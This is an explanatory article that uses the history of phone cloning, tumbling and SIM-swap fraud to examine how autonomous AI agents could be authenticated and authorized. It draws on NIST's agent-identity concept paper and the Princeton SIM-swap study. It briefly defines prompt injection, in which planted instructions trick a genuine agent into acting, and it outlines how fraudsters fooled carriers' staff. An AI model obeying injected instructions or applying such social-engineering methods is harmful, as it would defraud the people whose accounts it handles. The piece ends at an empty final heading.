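# Lessons from telecom identity fraud for authenticating autonomous AI agents

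## What does it mean for a phone or an AI agent to prove its identity?

Telecom identity fraud means using a phone network under another person's identity, or under one that belongs to nobody. Criminals have used it to make calls at a stranger's expense and to receive the security codes that a bank sends to a stranger's phone. Phone companies have fought it for decades, while AI agents are much newer. An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions on networks for someone, often without approval of each step. An agent that books flights or moves money has to prove to other computers that it is what it claims to be and has permission to act, roughly as a mobile phone does when someone switches it on in a foreign country.

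### One phone call and one booking

In a hypothetical example, a woman from Ohio phones her bank while on holiday in Lisbon. A few weeks earlier, she gave a travel company's AI agent her dates for the trip and a limit of $1,500, and it bought a flight from an airline and a room from a hotel.

Both cases start with an *identifier*, a name or number that indicates who someone claims to be. Hers is her phone number, and the agent's is whatever name or account number it gives the airline. An identifier proves nothing, because anyone can state one. The *Glossary* in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Proud-Madruga and colleagues, 2025) also requires that an identifier is "never assigned to any other entity within that context". Phone numbers don't meet this requirement over time, because operators (the companies that run phone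 networks) give cancelled numbers to new customers.

A *credential* is evidence for a claimed identity. The woman's is a secret key inside her SIM card, the small chip that her operator gave her. The agent's is often a token, a string of characters that a server issued to it. *Authentication* is the check that the claimed identity is genuine, and its reliability depends a lot on the kind of credential. A *bearer credential* works for anyone who holds a copy, as a cloakroom ticket does. The alternative is *proof of possession*, in which the holder shows that they have a secret key without sending it. Phones do this by *challenge-response*, in which the network sends a new number, the SIM combines it with the key, and the network checks the result. An eavesdropper learns the result but not the key, and can't reuse the result because the network sends a different number each time.

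NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post by Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo, warns that people often equip AI agents with long-lived tokens and API keys (fixed strings that let a program use an online service). Such keys "do not prove identity", because any person or program that obtains one can use it.

*Authorization* is the decision about what an authenticated party may do. The operator decides whether the woman's plan covers calls from Portugal. Someone also has to decide whether the agent may spend $1,500, and whether it may cancel the flight next week. Even perfect authentication doesn't help if that decision is careless, because an agent with genuine credentials and overly broad permission can do a lot of damage.

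The woman's permission to the agent is *delegation*, which means letting another party act under one's own authority. Delegation plays little part in the phone call, where the network cannot detect whether she has asked her husband to ring the bank on her phone. The booking depends entirely on delegation, which can form a chain if the travel company's agent passes the hotel search to another company's agent. The permission should narrow at each step. Here, the second agent needs permission to reserve a room but not to use her airline account.

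An *attestation* is a signed statement by one party about another, or about a system's hardware and the software running on it. If the woman had called from home, her phone company could have signed a statement about her right to use the number. A cloud company that hosts the agent could sign a statement about the program on its machines. The signature shows who made the statement and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the statement is true. The *relying party*, whoever accepts a credential and acts on it, therefore has to judge how far to trust the signer. The bank, the airline and the Portuguese phone network are all relying parties here.

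*Revocation* cancels a credential before it expires. If the woman loses her phone, her operator can disable the SIM. If she calls off the trip, the travel company has to revoke the agent's tokens, and every airline and hotel that would accept one has to find out.

### How a foreign network recognises a phone

A phone's handset has a serial number that identifies the device, and its SIM has a subscriber number that identifies the customer's account. The SIM also holds the secret key. According to NIST's *Guide to LTE Security* (2017), which covers 4G networks, that key exists only in the SIM's tamper-resistant chip and the operator's central subscriber database, and must never leave either. The number that people dial is separate from the serial number and the subscriber number. The operator's records link it to a SIM, and the operator's staff can link it to a different SIM.

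The woman's American operator runs her *home network*. In Lisbon her phone connects by radio to the base station of a Portuguese operator, the *visited network*, which has no copy of her key. The two networks and the SIM get around this in a few steps:

1. The phone sends its subscriber number, or a temporary substitute, to the visited network.
2. The visited network forwards it to the home network, along with its own network identity.
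3. The home network picks a random number R and feeds it, with the secret key K and a counter, into a cryptographic function. Out come the answer that the real SIM should give, a token that vouches for the challenge, and material for encryption keys.
4. The visited network receives these, keeps the expected answer to itself, and passes R and the token to the phone.
5. The SIM uses its own copy of K to check the token, computes its answer and sends it back.
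6. The visited network compares the two answers and, if they match, accepts the SIM.

The Portuguese operator has checked a stranger's SIM without learning the key, and the SIM has some assurance about the network too. But according to NIST's guide, the exchange authenticates the card "but not the user or mobile device". A thief who moves the SIM to another handset passes the check, unless the owner has set a PIN on the card. The network may separately check the handset's serial number against a register of blocked devices.

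The two operators in this exchange communicate through control messages, called signalling, which networks use to track where a phone is and where to deliver its calls and texts. Older networks exchange these messages through a protocol called SS7, and 4G networks through a newer one called Diameter. The check on the SIM doesn't, by itself, show that a message that appears to come from a Portuguese operator really does. *3GPP 5G Security*, a journal article on the 5G standards, connects attacks on both protocols with the trust that networks placed in their links with each other. The designers of 5G responded by putting a protective gateway between the home and visited networks.

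### Which agent is this?

An AI agent has more parts than a phone, and they are easier to confuse. The *model* is the trained AI system that works out what to do next, and many companies may use the same one. A *running instance* is one execution of the agent, with its own instructions, working data and credentials. It might last for months or for a few seconds. The *agent operator* is the company that runs the agent, here the travel company. The *principal* is the person or organisation the agent acts for, here the woman. The agent also contacts tools and services, such as the airline's booking system.

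The instance passes the woman's instructions to the model, which might output a request for a list of flights. Ordinary software around the model fetches the list, using whatever credentials the software holds, and returns it to the model. The model then picks a flight or requests more information. This loop can repeat many times before anyone buys a ticket.

Suppose the airline receives two hundred bookings for the same seat, all apparently from this agent, and its staff want to know which agent is responsible. They could mean the model, if they suspect a fault that would also affect other companies' agents, or the instance, if one execution has gone wrong and they want to stop it without disturbing the rest. They mean the agent operator if they want someone to call or bill. They mean the principal if they want to know who authorized the purchases, although the principal may have wanted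 only one seat.

A credential can answer one of these questions and leave the others open. An API key in the travel company's name points to the agent operator, but a thief may be using it. If the woman gives the agent her airline password, the airline sees only the woman and may not realise that software is involved. Fisher and Galluzzo describe such sharing as common. They want agents to have their own identifiers and credentials, bound to the identity of the user or system that operates them. Spruce Systems (2026), a company that commented on NIST's plans, would tie an agent's identity to its permissions and the environment it runs in. That would help the airline's staff isolate a faulty instance, but they wouldn't know what the woman had agreed to unless the credential also included that information.

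Phone networks face a milder version of the identity problem that AI agents pose. The person speaking may not be the account holder, and the SIM may be in someone else's handset. The networks chose to authenticate the SIM and left the rest to contracts, PINs and banks' security questions. The AI industry has not yet agreed on what to authenticate when an agent identifies itself.

### The questions that NIST has put to industry

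*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) is a concept paper from NIST's cybersecurity centre on how existing identity standards should apply to agents. It provides the most systematic public list of what remains to be decided in the United States. NIST published the draft on February 5, 2026 and took comments until April 2.

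Booth and colleagues ask what information an agent's identity must include, whether it should be fixed or last only as long as a task, and whether to tie it to particular hardware, software or organisational boundaries. Phones offer a precedent for combining fixed and temporary identities, since a SIM has a permanent subscriber number and the network also assigns temporary ones, partly to make tracking harder. Booth and colleagues also ask what counts as strong authentication for an agent and how to issue, update and revoke its keys.

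Booth and colleagues list more questions about authorization than about any other topic, and that emphasis is probably justified. Security engineers try to give each program the least access its job requires, but a company may not be able to fully predict an agent's job when it deploys the agent. An agent might also combine several documents that a user is allowed to read into an answer that the user shouldn't see. The questions include how permissions could change as the agent's situation changes, how an agent could prove its authority for a specific action or convey its intent, and how to link the agent to the human who delegated the task.

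Some of the remaining questions are about how to keep tamper-proof logs and ensure *non-repudiation*, meaning that nobody can falsely deny having made a transaction. Others are about *prompt injection*, in which someone gets the model to follow instructions by putting them in material the agent reads. Strong authentication does little to prevent this, because an agent tricked into a bad purchase is still the genuine agent.

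The concept paper names six standards for possible use. The last column applies each to the Lisbon trip.

| Standard | What it does | Possible use in the booking |
|---|---|---|
| Model Context Protocol (MCP) | Gives models and agents a common way to find and use outside tools and data | The agent reaches the airline's booking tool |
| OAuth 2.0/2.1 | Governs the tokens that grant access to a service | The woman grants limited access without sharing her password |
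| OpenID Connect | Adds information about identity and login to OAuth | The airline learns which customer logged in |
| SPIFFE/SPIRE | Issues cryptographic identities to running programs | The travel company distinguishes its own programs |
| SCIM | Automates the creation, updating and removal of identities across systems | The travel company retires an agent everywhere at once |
| Next Generation Access Control (NGAC) | Decides access from policies and the attributes of users and resources | A policy permits bookings but blocks refunds to a new card |

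SPIFFE is most useful for identifying which program is running, and OpenID Connect for identifying which user is behind it. None of the six is mainly about identifying the model. The concept paper also draws on three sets of NIST guidelines, which cover digital identity, protecting tokens, and "zero trust", an approach in which a system doesn't trust a request just because it comes from inside the company's network.

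NIST's digital identity guidelines need considerable adaptation for AI agents. Its *Digital Identity Model* defines the "subject" whose identity is at issue as a person. Responses to a separate NIST request about agent security generally agreed that the guidelines are the foundation but are incomplete for agents, according to the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026).

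In September, NIST (2026) finalized guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens. The concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to the programme for a November talk by Galluzzo (2026), *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, and NIST plans a project to demonstrate working methods. NCCoE has released a summary of the comments and is still inviting more, according to its page *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (which uses "SI", for "Super Intelligence", to mean AI). In August, the US intelligence official Doug Cossa said that government agencies had no unified system for establishing the identity of AI agents, as reported in PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

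### Three ways for an identity to fail

Phone networks have had long experience of three failures, each of which breaks a different part of the arrangement.

Early American mobile phones identified themselves by transmitting a serial number and a phone number. Criminals who captured both could make a clone, a second phone that passed for the first. The closest equivalent for an agent is a leaked API key or bearer token. In both cases, the system checking identity accepts information that a thief can copy and resend.

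In a SIM swap, a criminal deceives or bribes a mobile operator's staff into moving a victim's phone number to another SIM. The criminal doesn't need to copy the key on the victim's SIM. The challenge-response check still works as designed, but it authenticates the criminal because the operator's record now links the victim's number to the wrong SIM. Companies that run agents will also need a way to replace lost credentials, and whoever controls that process can give an agent's identity to an impostor.

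Phone operators have accepted SS7 messages from one another largely on trust, so a company with access to the network, or a criminal who gains it, can send false ones. The same problem arises when one organisation accepts another's AI agents, or its statements about them. Booth and colleagues leave much of this problem for later. Their first project concentrates on agents within an enterprise, where the company can see and control more, and excludes outside agents from untrusted sources. Phone companies could not postpone the problem, because they must exchange messages with other operators to offer roaming.

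## Why could early mobile phones be cloned, and what stopped it?

Cellular phone service, in which a network of local radio stations passes a call along as the caller moves, began in the United States in 1983. A phone on these early networks identified itself by radio with two numbers. The *mobile identification number* (MIN) was the customer's ten-digit phone number, and the *electronic serial number* (ESN) was stored in the handset by the manufacturer. The phone transmitted both numbers when it made a call, and at intervals while it was on so that the network could track its location. If the network's records showed that the pair belonged to a paying customer, the network connected the call and billed that customer.

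The House Judiciary Committee's *Cellular Telephone Fraud* (1997), the record of a hearing that September, explains in detail what went wrong. The designers had masked the two numbers with only a simple code, so anyone with a suitable receiver could recover them. Federal rules required manufacturers to make the serial number unalterable, but criminals found ways to alter it. The network accepted the two numbers as its only proof of identity, even though the phone broadcast them to everyone in range. The pair was therefore a bearer credential that customers exposed every time they used it.

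### Tumbling

The first serious fraud on these networks exploited the way operators handled roaming, and it didn't require a real customer's pair of numbers. A federal judge described the roaming process in an opinion that the committee reprinted. When a visitor's phone tried to make a call, the local operator could tell from the MIN that the phone belonged to another operator's customer, but it couldn't immediately check the pair. To avoid keeping the visitor waiting, it connected the call and sent the pair to a clearing house in San Angelo, Texas. If the clearing house found no match, the operator refused further calls from that pair.

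So the first call made under a new identity was free. Criminals exploited this by altering phones to present a different identity for each call, a practice called *tumbling*. Operators had no customer to bill and absorbed the cost, which one appeals court put at over $100 million in 1992.

The remedy was an industry standard for pre-call validation, under which the network connected a call only after confirming that the MIN and ESN belonged together. RCR Wireless' *The Crime Defined*, a glossary in a trade newspaper, credits this with having "virtually eliminated" tumbling. But another phone could still pass the check by sending a real customer's MIN and ESN. Once invented numbers stopped working, criminals needed real ones, which customers' phones were broadcasting.

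### Cloning

According to Thomas Wheeler, president of the Cellular Telecommunications Industry Association (CTIA), cloning became a significant problem in 1990. Criminals collected numbers wherever many phones passed by, such as busy roads and airports, and programmed them into other phones. When someone dialled the customer's number, the network rang whichever phone it found first.

At the 1997 hearing, a Secret Service agent cloned a colleague's phone in the committee room, and the chairman made a call on the copy. The agent's equipment had picked up the identifiers of 86 phones in about an hour.

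Some cloners ran "call-sell" businesses, which sold cheap long-distance calls at the expense of strangers. In one case, accomplices in New York collected numbers and sent a new list by express delivery every day to a man in West Palm Beach, Florida, who used the numbers to connect calls for customers in the Middle East. Agents seized about 26,000 stolen numbers. Drug traffickers valued cloned phones more for anonymity. Investigators needed two or three weeks to get permission for a wiretap, and by then the suspect had often switched to another clone.

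Operators didn't make their customers pay for fraudulent calls. RCR Wireless' *Carriers Combating 'Clone 'n Roam' Fraud in Markets* explains that an operator mostly lost revenue when a clone was used in its own territory, but lost cash when the clone was used elsewhere, because it had to reimburse the operator that carried the calls. By about 1996, most cloners were stealing numbers in one city and using them in another, where the home operator was slower to notice.

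### The stopgaps

In 1992, the engineering committee responsible for the American standards began work on a proper authentication method, which it published in 1994. Phones that supported it went on sale about a year later. Tens of millions of older phones were already in use, and operators needed a way to protect those too.

Some carriers tried personal identification numbers (PINs), which the customer had to enter before a call went through. After Bell Atlantic Nynex Mobile introduced them in New York, reported fraud cases fell 80 percent between January and July 1995. RCR Wireless reported that fraud then began rising again because criminals had learned to intercept the PINs. The list of stolen numbers from the Florida case also included PINs. PINs had the same weakness as the ESN and MIN because the phone sent them by radio in a form that a thief could capture and reuse.

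*Usage profiling*, which the phone companies borrowed from credit card companies, looked for calls that didn't fit the customer. If the same phone seemed to call from New York at 1:00 and Miami at 1:20, one of the calls probably came from a clone. Profiling worked with any handset and was hard to evade completely, but a clone had to make some suspicious calls before the system could flag it. Detection usually took 24 to 48 hours, though it sometimes took only minutes. Profiling was also weak against roaming, since the home operator might not receive the call records in time, and against phones that switched to a new stolen identity after each call.

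Operators dealt with roaming partly by intercepting a traveller's first call from a new city and asking for a billing address or a mother's maiden name. A thief who had only the two numbers wouldn't know the answers, but the customer had to speak them over a radio link that early phones didn't encrypt.

*Radio fingerprinting* was the most effective of the stopgaps. The US military had developed it to recognise individual transmitters. Small physical differences between handsets, such as a bent antenna, give each one a slightly different signal. The operator recorded the usual signal for each customer's ESN and MIN, and cut off a call if the numbers were right but the signal didn't match. Wheeler told a congressman that the system wouldn't block him for using his phone in his wife's car, because the operator built up its record over a long period.

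Fingerprinting identified a phone by the quirks of its transmitter, which a cloner couldn't copy along with the phone's numbers, and customers didn't need new phones. Wheeler told the committee that it had cut cloning fraud by up to 80 percent in some large cities. That figure is the best result from an industry with reasons to sound optimistic, but evidence from Britain also suggests the method worked. In *Telecom System Security*, a chapter of his 2001 textbook *Security Engineering*, Ross Anderson writes that Vodafone used it to nearly eliminate the cloning of its older, analogue phones. It was expensive, because Vodafone had to modify its base stations. In 1997, Wheeler complained that the American systems still weren't interoperable, which limited their use against clones that roamed.

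### A secret that stays off the air

The 1994 standard replaced the broadcast password with challenge-response. Qualcomm's *CDMA 1xRTT Security Overview* (2002), a white paper by a company that designed much of the technology, describes the method as later digital networks used it:

1. The phone and its home operator's authentication centre each hold a copy of a 64-bit secret key. The phone never transmits it.
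2. The home network sends the phone a random number. The phone and the authentication centre each feed that number, the secret key and the ESN into the same cryptographic algorithm. Both get the same 128-bit result, called the *shared secret data*.
3. To check the phone, the network sends a challenge, which is another random number. It can broadcast one challenge to every phone in the area, which is fast, or send a separate one to a particular phone.
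4. The phone combines the challenge with half of the shared secret and sends back an 18-bit answer.
5. The network does the same calculation and compares the results.

The phone computes its answer from the shared secret, rather than directly from the permanent key, so that other operators can check the phone without learning that key. The home operator can give the shared secret to a network that the customer is visiting, which can then issue its own challenges. Later the home operator can replace the shared secret by sending a new random number. In Qualcomm's description, the phone and the authentication centre each compute the shared secret, and only the random numbers and the answers go over the air. John Marinho, who chaired the standards committee, was speaking loosely when he told Congress that the shared secret itself travels over the radio link.

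A toy version with small numbers shows why eavesdropping stops being useful. Suppose the secret key is 417, the serial number is 52 and the network's first random number is 9. The rule for the shared secret is to multiply the key by the random number, add the serial number and keep the last three digits:

417 × 9 + 52 = 3,805, which gives 805.

The rule for answering a challenge is to multiply it by the shared secret, divide by 97 and send the remainder. The network sends the challenge 36:

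805 × 36 = 28,980, which leaves a remainder of 74.

The phone answers 74, the network gets 74 as well, and the call goes through. A thief with a receiver now knows the serial number, the 9, the 36 and the 74. He builds a clone and tries to make a call. This time the challenge is 51:

805 × 51 = 41,055, which leaves a remainder of 24.

If he replays 74, the network refuses the call. In the toy version, though, the arithmetic is easy to reverse, so he could use one recorded exchange to work out the answer to any challenge. The designers of the real algorithm meant it to be impractical to reverse.

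He could also guess. The toy version has 97 possible remainders, so a guess succeeds about one time in 97. An 18-bit answer has 2¹⁸ possible values, so the odds are 1 in 262,144. If each attempt gets a new challenge, a wrong guess doesn't help him narrow down the next one. He would then need about 182,000 attempts for an even chance of succeeding once, and the operator would see the failures accumulate.

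The key has to be much longer than the answer because someone who has recorded a few real exchanges can test possible keys against them on his own computer, where the operator can't see or limit the attempts. A 64-bit key has about 18 quintillion possible values.

### Noticing that a clone exists

The method fails if a thief gets the key. Qualcomm calls the key's security the most important component of the system and lists several ways to put the key in a phone: the factory could install it, a shop could install it when it sells the phone, the customer could enter it, or the network could set it up over the air. Some of these options expose the key to people who might copy it.

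The standard therefore included a simple way to detect a copy. The phone and the network each count certain events, such as calls, using a 6-bit counter, which has 64 possible values. Suppose a thief copies everything on a phone, including its key, when its count is 12. He makes three calls, and the network's count rises to 15. When the real customer next makes a call, her phone reports 12. Its answer to the challenge is correct, but the counts disagree, so the operator learns that two phones are using one identity.

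The mismatch doesn't show which phone is the real one. If the customer had called first, the thief's phone would have had the wrong count. Marinho expected the operator's staff to contact the subscriber and find out which phone was genuine. The operator could then put a new key in that phone, which would shut out the clone.

European operators had built challenge-response into their digital system, GSM, from its launch in 1992, and stored the key on a removable SIM card. Many of them relied on an algorithm the industry tried to keep secret. When the design leaked, researchers found a flaw that let anyone holding a SIM card extract its key within hours. Anderson blames the secrecy, because outside experts would probably have spotted the flaw early. But he had no reliable report of outsiders using such weaknesses for fraud. An attacker had to get hold of each card, which is far less convenient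 than collecting numbers from passing cars.

### How far did the losses fall?

All the published estimates show a large drop between 1996 and 1998, but they disagree about its size. Most of the figures appear in two trade press articles, *Fraud Shows First Decline* (Gregson, 1998) and *Is Wireless Fraud on the Decline?* (Gregson, 1999).

| Year | US losses | Origin of the figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
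| 1996 | $650 million | Industry estimate, quoted by the Secret Service | House Judiciary Committee |
| 1996 | About $750 million | "Cloning and other means" | Qualcomm |
| 1996 | Over $800 million | CTIA | Gregson (1999) |
| 1996 | $840 million | Fraud manager at the operator AirTouch | Gregson (1998) |
| 1998 | About $150 million | CTIA, after the year ended | Gregson (1999) |
| 1998 | Just under $200 million | CTIA, forecast in November 1998 | Gregson (1998) |
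| 1998 | $450 million | The same AirTouch manager, forecast in November 1998 | Gregson (1998) |

A Bell Atlantic manager gave a more extreme estimate at a 1997 conference, putting American losses at $4 billion, according to RCR Wireless' *With Help of Authentication, Wireless Fraud Is on the Decline* (1997).

Part of the trouble is that the industry had no standard way to count fraud. Some estimates were forecasts. Operators found it hard to tell fraudsters from ordinary customers who hadn't paid, and recorded some fraud as bad debt. Airtime was also getting cheaper, so the same number of stolen minutes produced a smaller loss. A manager at Lightbridge, which sold anti-fraud products, told Gregson that the number of incidents wasn't falling at all. She had an interest in saying so, and CTIA had an interest in announcing a victory.

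The AirTouch manager said fraud fell by 62 percent, but a fall from $840 million to $450 million is 46 percent. His figure matches the fall in fraud as a share of revenue, from 4 percent to 1.5 percent. Because revenue was growing quickly, an operator could report a much lower share without much change in the number of crimes.

Courts also struggled to value a single stolen identity. *Cellular Telephone Cloning* (Biderman, Blanchard and colleagues, 2000), a staff report for the US Sentencing Commission, cites average losses of $760 per stolen pair of numbers, from CTIA, and $1,606 per cloned phone, from the Secret Service. Unused stolen numbers were counted in only 24 percent of the cloning cases examined for the report.

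The decline was real, I think most readers of these figures would agree, but its causes are harder to separate.

Challenge-response can't account for all of the decline, because most customers didn't have it yet. In September 1997, when Wheeler was already reporting dramatic reductions, only 30 percent of phones in use could support the new standard. There were over 50 million subscribers, so about 35 million phones couldn't. A supplier of anti-fraud software predicted in late 1998 that more than 90 million handsets might still be operating without authentication in 2000.

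CTIA credited an "arsenal of containment tools rather than a single magic bullet", which fits the timing, since fingerprinting and profiling protected old phones while customers gradually replaced them with models that could answer a challenge. The US telecoms regulator, the FCC, calls authentication "a very effective countermeasure to cloning" in its advisory *Cell Phone Fraud*, last updated in 2008. Coverage remained uneven for years, partly because the equipment could cost small operators more than their losses.

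### Did the fraud move elsewhere?

Blocking one kind of fraud may cause *displacement*, in which criminals switch to another method, place or victim. Clarke, Kemper and Wyckoff (2001), in *Controlling Cell Phone Fraud in the US*, found little sign of displacement to other forms of cell phone fraud. They concluded that technical countermeasures had virtually eliminated cloning and tumbling by the end of the 1990s, apparently at a worthwhile cost.

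The Secret Service, however, told Congress that cloning was spreading to smaller cities as operators in the big markets installed defences. One Midwestern operator with 25 employees lost nearly $200,000 after criminals used ten of its customers' numbers in the Northeast. The fraud manager of a small Georgia operator also complained to RCR Wireless about the spread, and his company eventually installed authentication too. These reports don't contradict Clarke and colleagues, whose conclusion is about other forms of fraud. Cloning in a smaller city is the same fraud in a new place, and it lasts only until operators there install defences.

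*Subscription fraud*, in which someone signs up for service under a false identity and never intends to pay, is harder to stop than cloning. Challenge-response doesn't help, because the criminal has a genuine phone with a genuine key. The operator made its mistake earlier, when it opened the account. Aerial Communications, which ran GSM networks in six American markets, had seen no cloning by 1997, but it had seen subscription fraud, and criminals had paid some of its employees for customer information. *Phones*, a chapter in the 2020 edition of Anderson's textbook, describes the same shift, with criminals turning to stolen credit cards, stolen identities and bribed insiders when GSM made cloning difficult.

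CTIA's figures also suggest that some fraud shifted from technical methods, such as cloning, to subscription fraud. Its head of fraud prevention told Gregson that losses in 1998 were split evenly between the two. He expected the total to stay level in 1999, with subscription fraud rising and technical fraud falling. By 2008, the FCC described subscription fraud as the main type and cited industry losses of more than $150 million a year.

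However, total fraud losses were $650 million or more in 1996, and an estimate that Qualcomm quotes for 2000 is just over $180 million. Even if all of the 2000 losses came from subscription fraud that had replaced cloning, most of the earlier loss would still have disappeared.

The official totals are in doubt mainly because subscription fraud left an unpaid bill that looked like any other bad debt, whereas operators found out about cloning when honest customers disputed their bills. A fraud manager at BellSouth had heard a rule of thumb that about a third of an operator's problem bad debt was really subscription fraud, though she wasn't sure it was that high. If that figure is even roughly right, the totals understate displacement, because cloners who switched to subscription fraud moved into the category that operators were worst at counting. The evidence supports a large net reduction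 in fraud with partial displacement, but doesn't allow a precise estimate of either.

A manager at Vanguard Cellular said he would rather deal with subscription fraud than cloning, because his company could shut off the service at the first sign of false information.

### The law catches up

Congress extended federal fraud law to cloned phones in 1994, but prosecutors had to prove "intent to defraud". Sellers of cloning equipment exploited this requirement by advertising their products for educational use only.

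The wording mattered in the case of Don Billy Yates Jr., of Lexington, Kentucky. For $150, he would copy a customer's identifiers into a second handset, giving the customer two phones on one number for a single monthly fee. He advertised the service openly. In December 1995, a judge refused to dismiss the charges, reasoning that Yates was depriving operators of the fees for a second phone, but the jury acquitted him. According to Wheeler's testimony, it did so because Yates hadn't believed the service was illegal and therefore had no intent to defraud.

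Wheeler said such difficulties discouraged prosecutors from pursuing cloners. Representative Bob Barr, a former prosecutor, was sceptical. He argued that if the equipment had no legitimate use outside the industry and law enforcement, an expert witness could say so and a jury could infer the intent. He also doubted that banning possession would do much against international groups.

Under the U.S. *Wireless Telephone Protection Act* (1998), prosecutors no longer had to prove intent to defraud in cases involving hardware or software configured to clone phones, but they still had to show that the defendant knew what the equipment was for. The Act kept the intent requirement for scanning receivers, which have legitimate uses. Biderman and colleagues put the maximum sentence for a first cloning offence at 15 years.

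The Act took effect in April 1998, after losses had begun to fall, so it can't have started the decline. Arrests alone hadn't started it either. Arrests in Los Angeles rose from 500 in 1994 to about 1,800 in 1995, but national losses stayed near 4 percent of industry revenue through 1996.

Congress deliberately left the FCC to decide whether small shops could keep cloning second phones for legitimate customers, much as Yates had done. In 1998, an FCC official told fraud managers that they might dislike the practice, but that their marketing departments liked it.

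## Why do SIM swaps succeed, and which checks have reduced them?

Challenge-response does not prevent a SIM swap, because the operator's staff link the victim's number to the criminal's SIM. That SIM has its own genuine key, so it passes every cryptographic check. The victim's phone loses service, and the criminal's phone receives the victim's calls and texts.

Operators have to move numbers to new SIMs because customers lose phones, damage SIMs and buy new handsets, and they expect to keep their numbers. American customers can also take a number to another company, which criminals exploit in a crime known as *port-out fraud*. The hardest case for customer service is a caller who says she has lost her phone. Whether she is honest or a thief, she can't show that she holds the old SIM, so the operator has to rely on other evidence.

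A stolen number wouldn't be worth much if it carried only conversations. But many banks, email providers and social networks send one-time codes by text message and treat whoever enters the code as the account holder. Some also let users reset a forgotten password this way. A bank that does so depends on a decision by the phone company's staff, who may have no idea what the number protects. (Criminals can also divert texts by sending false messages between phone networks, which leaves the victim's SIM record unchanged.)

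### Fifty calls to customer service

*An Empirical Study of Wireless Carrier Authentication for SIM Swaps* (Lee, Kaiser and colleagues, 2020) is the most detailed public test of operators' checks. The Princeton University researchers created ten identities and opened a prepaid account for each one at each of five American phone operators. They used each account for at least a week to build up a history of calls and texts.

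Between May and July 2019, research assistants phoned the carriers and asked them to move each number to a new SIM. They simulated a weak attacker who knew the customer's name and phone number and could influence the account's history from outside, but hadn't broken into anything. When they couldn't answer a question, they gave a wrong answer or said they had forgotten.

| Carrier | Successful swaps, out of 10 | What got the caller through |
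|---|---|---|
| AT&T | 10 | Details of the last payment (8), recent calls (2) |
| T-Mobile | 10 | Recent calls (10) |
| Verizon | 10 | Recent calls (9), details of the last payment (1) |
| Tracfone | 6 | Nothing: staff skipped authentication (6) |
| US Mobile | 3 | Nothing: staff skipped authentication (3) |

The callers succeeded 39 times out of 50. The three largest carriers let them through every time, even though they had much better checks available, such as a PIN or a code sent to the customer's existing phone. Carriers that used PINs always asked for the PIN first. When the caller got it wrong, the representative tried another question, and one right answer was enough, however many wrong ones came before it.

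A hypothetical calculation shows how much damage this does. Suppose a thief has a 1 percent chance of guessing a PIN, a 1 percent chance of obtaining a code from the victim's phone and a 90 percent chance of answering a question about recent activity. If the three chances are independent and any one answer will do, he fails only when all three attempts fail:

0.99 × 0.99 × 0.10 ≈ 0.098

Because the attacker needs to pass only one of the three checks, he succeeds about 90 percent of the time, and the two strong checks make almost no difference. Adding a fourth check, however good, would only give him another chance. If the carrier instead drops the question about recent activity and keeps the other two checks, his chance of success falls to about 2 percent.

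Security engineers already knew that thieves could look up a birthday or an address. Lee and colleagues found that an outsider could also create some of the payment and call history that carriers asked about, without logging in to the account. Correct answers about that history were therefore very weak evidence of who was calling.

Tracfone and US Mobile approved fewer swaps because they asked for personal details, such as an address or date of birth, that the simulated attacker didn't have. A real attacker could often find those details, so the lower number of approvals doesn't mean these carriers were safer. For more than a decade, federal rules had barred carriers from relying on such details when a customer asked for her call records, so a caller could face a stricter test to get a list of calls than to take control of the number.

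Representatives could also see the answers on their screens before they had authenticated the caller. One at AT&T told the caller whether his guesses at a date were getting closer. In several calls, US Mobile staff disclosed all or part of a customer's billing address. The computer systems let staff change a SIM without recording a successful check, so a representative who forgot to authenticate the caller could still complete the swap.

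The main sample was limited to prepaid accounts, which Lee and colleagues chose because they could open many without credit checks. Prepaid plans made up about 21 percent of US connections. The team later tried one ordinary monthly account at each of the three large carriers and found tentative signs of stronger checks, but three accounts are far too few to establish a difference. If the difference is real, prepaid customers, who are more likely to be poor, get weaker protection.

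### When a phone number is the only key

Lee and colleagues then looked at what a thief could do with a stolen phone number. They opened accounts at 145 websites that offered security codes by text message and recorded how each one handled logins and forgotten passwords.

At 83 of the websites, the recommended or compulsory settings were insecure because a thief who had the victim's password and controlled their phone number could get in. At 17, users could end up with settings under which control of the phone number alone was enough, and 13 of those sites recommended such settings or made them the default. These sites used a text message as the second check at login and also let users reset the password by text. Two-factor authentication is supposed to require two different things, typically a password and a phone, but here a thief who controlled the phone number could use it to reset the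 password and then pass the second check.

Seven sites left users exposed by enrolling them in text-message codes without telling them, and kept them enrolled even if they later chose a stronger method. Lee and colleagues reported the problem to the 17 most vulnerable sites in January 2020, but say that nine of them never fixed it.

In January 2024, attackers needed only control of a phone number to take over the US Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC) account on the social network X. An Alabama man used a forged identity card at a phone shop to get a replacement SIM for the number linked to the account of the SEC, the country's main financial markets regulator. His accomplices received the codes for resetting the password and posted a false announcement that the SEC had approved funds holding bitcoin. The price of bitcoin rose by more than $1,000, then fell by more than $2,000 when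 the agency corrected the post. Six months before the attack, SEC staff had asked X to turn off two-factor authentication because they were having trouble logging in. The man later pleaded guilty and was sentenced to 14 months in prison.

Carriers changed some practices after the Princeton experiment. T-Mobile told the researchers in January 2020 that it had stopped using call logs to authenticate customers, which removed the question all ten callers had used to get through. According to Lee and colleagues, the FCC's acting chair cited the study when the agency began work on new rules in 2021, and the final rules cited it more than 50 times.

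But repeated guessing still worked years later in Britain. *Mobile networks must step up to prevent Sim-swap fraud*, Cavaglieri's investigation for the consumer organisation Which?, describes a customer of the operator Lebara whom it calls Beth. Scammers contacted Lebara by online chat and got Beth's home address wrong. In another attempt, they said they had lost the phone and couldn't remember the password. On the third attempt, they gave the wrong digits for a number Beth often dialled, but Lebara agreed to remove her email address from the account anyway.

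Beth received a message confirming a SIM swap and immediately asked Lebara about it. An adviser told her it was a glitch. The criminals then took over two bank accounts and her PayPal account and spent about £3,500, which she got back. They kept targeting her accounts for nearly a month. Lebara told Which? that it uses industry-standard security practices.

### Are SIM swaps becoming less common?

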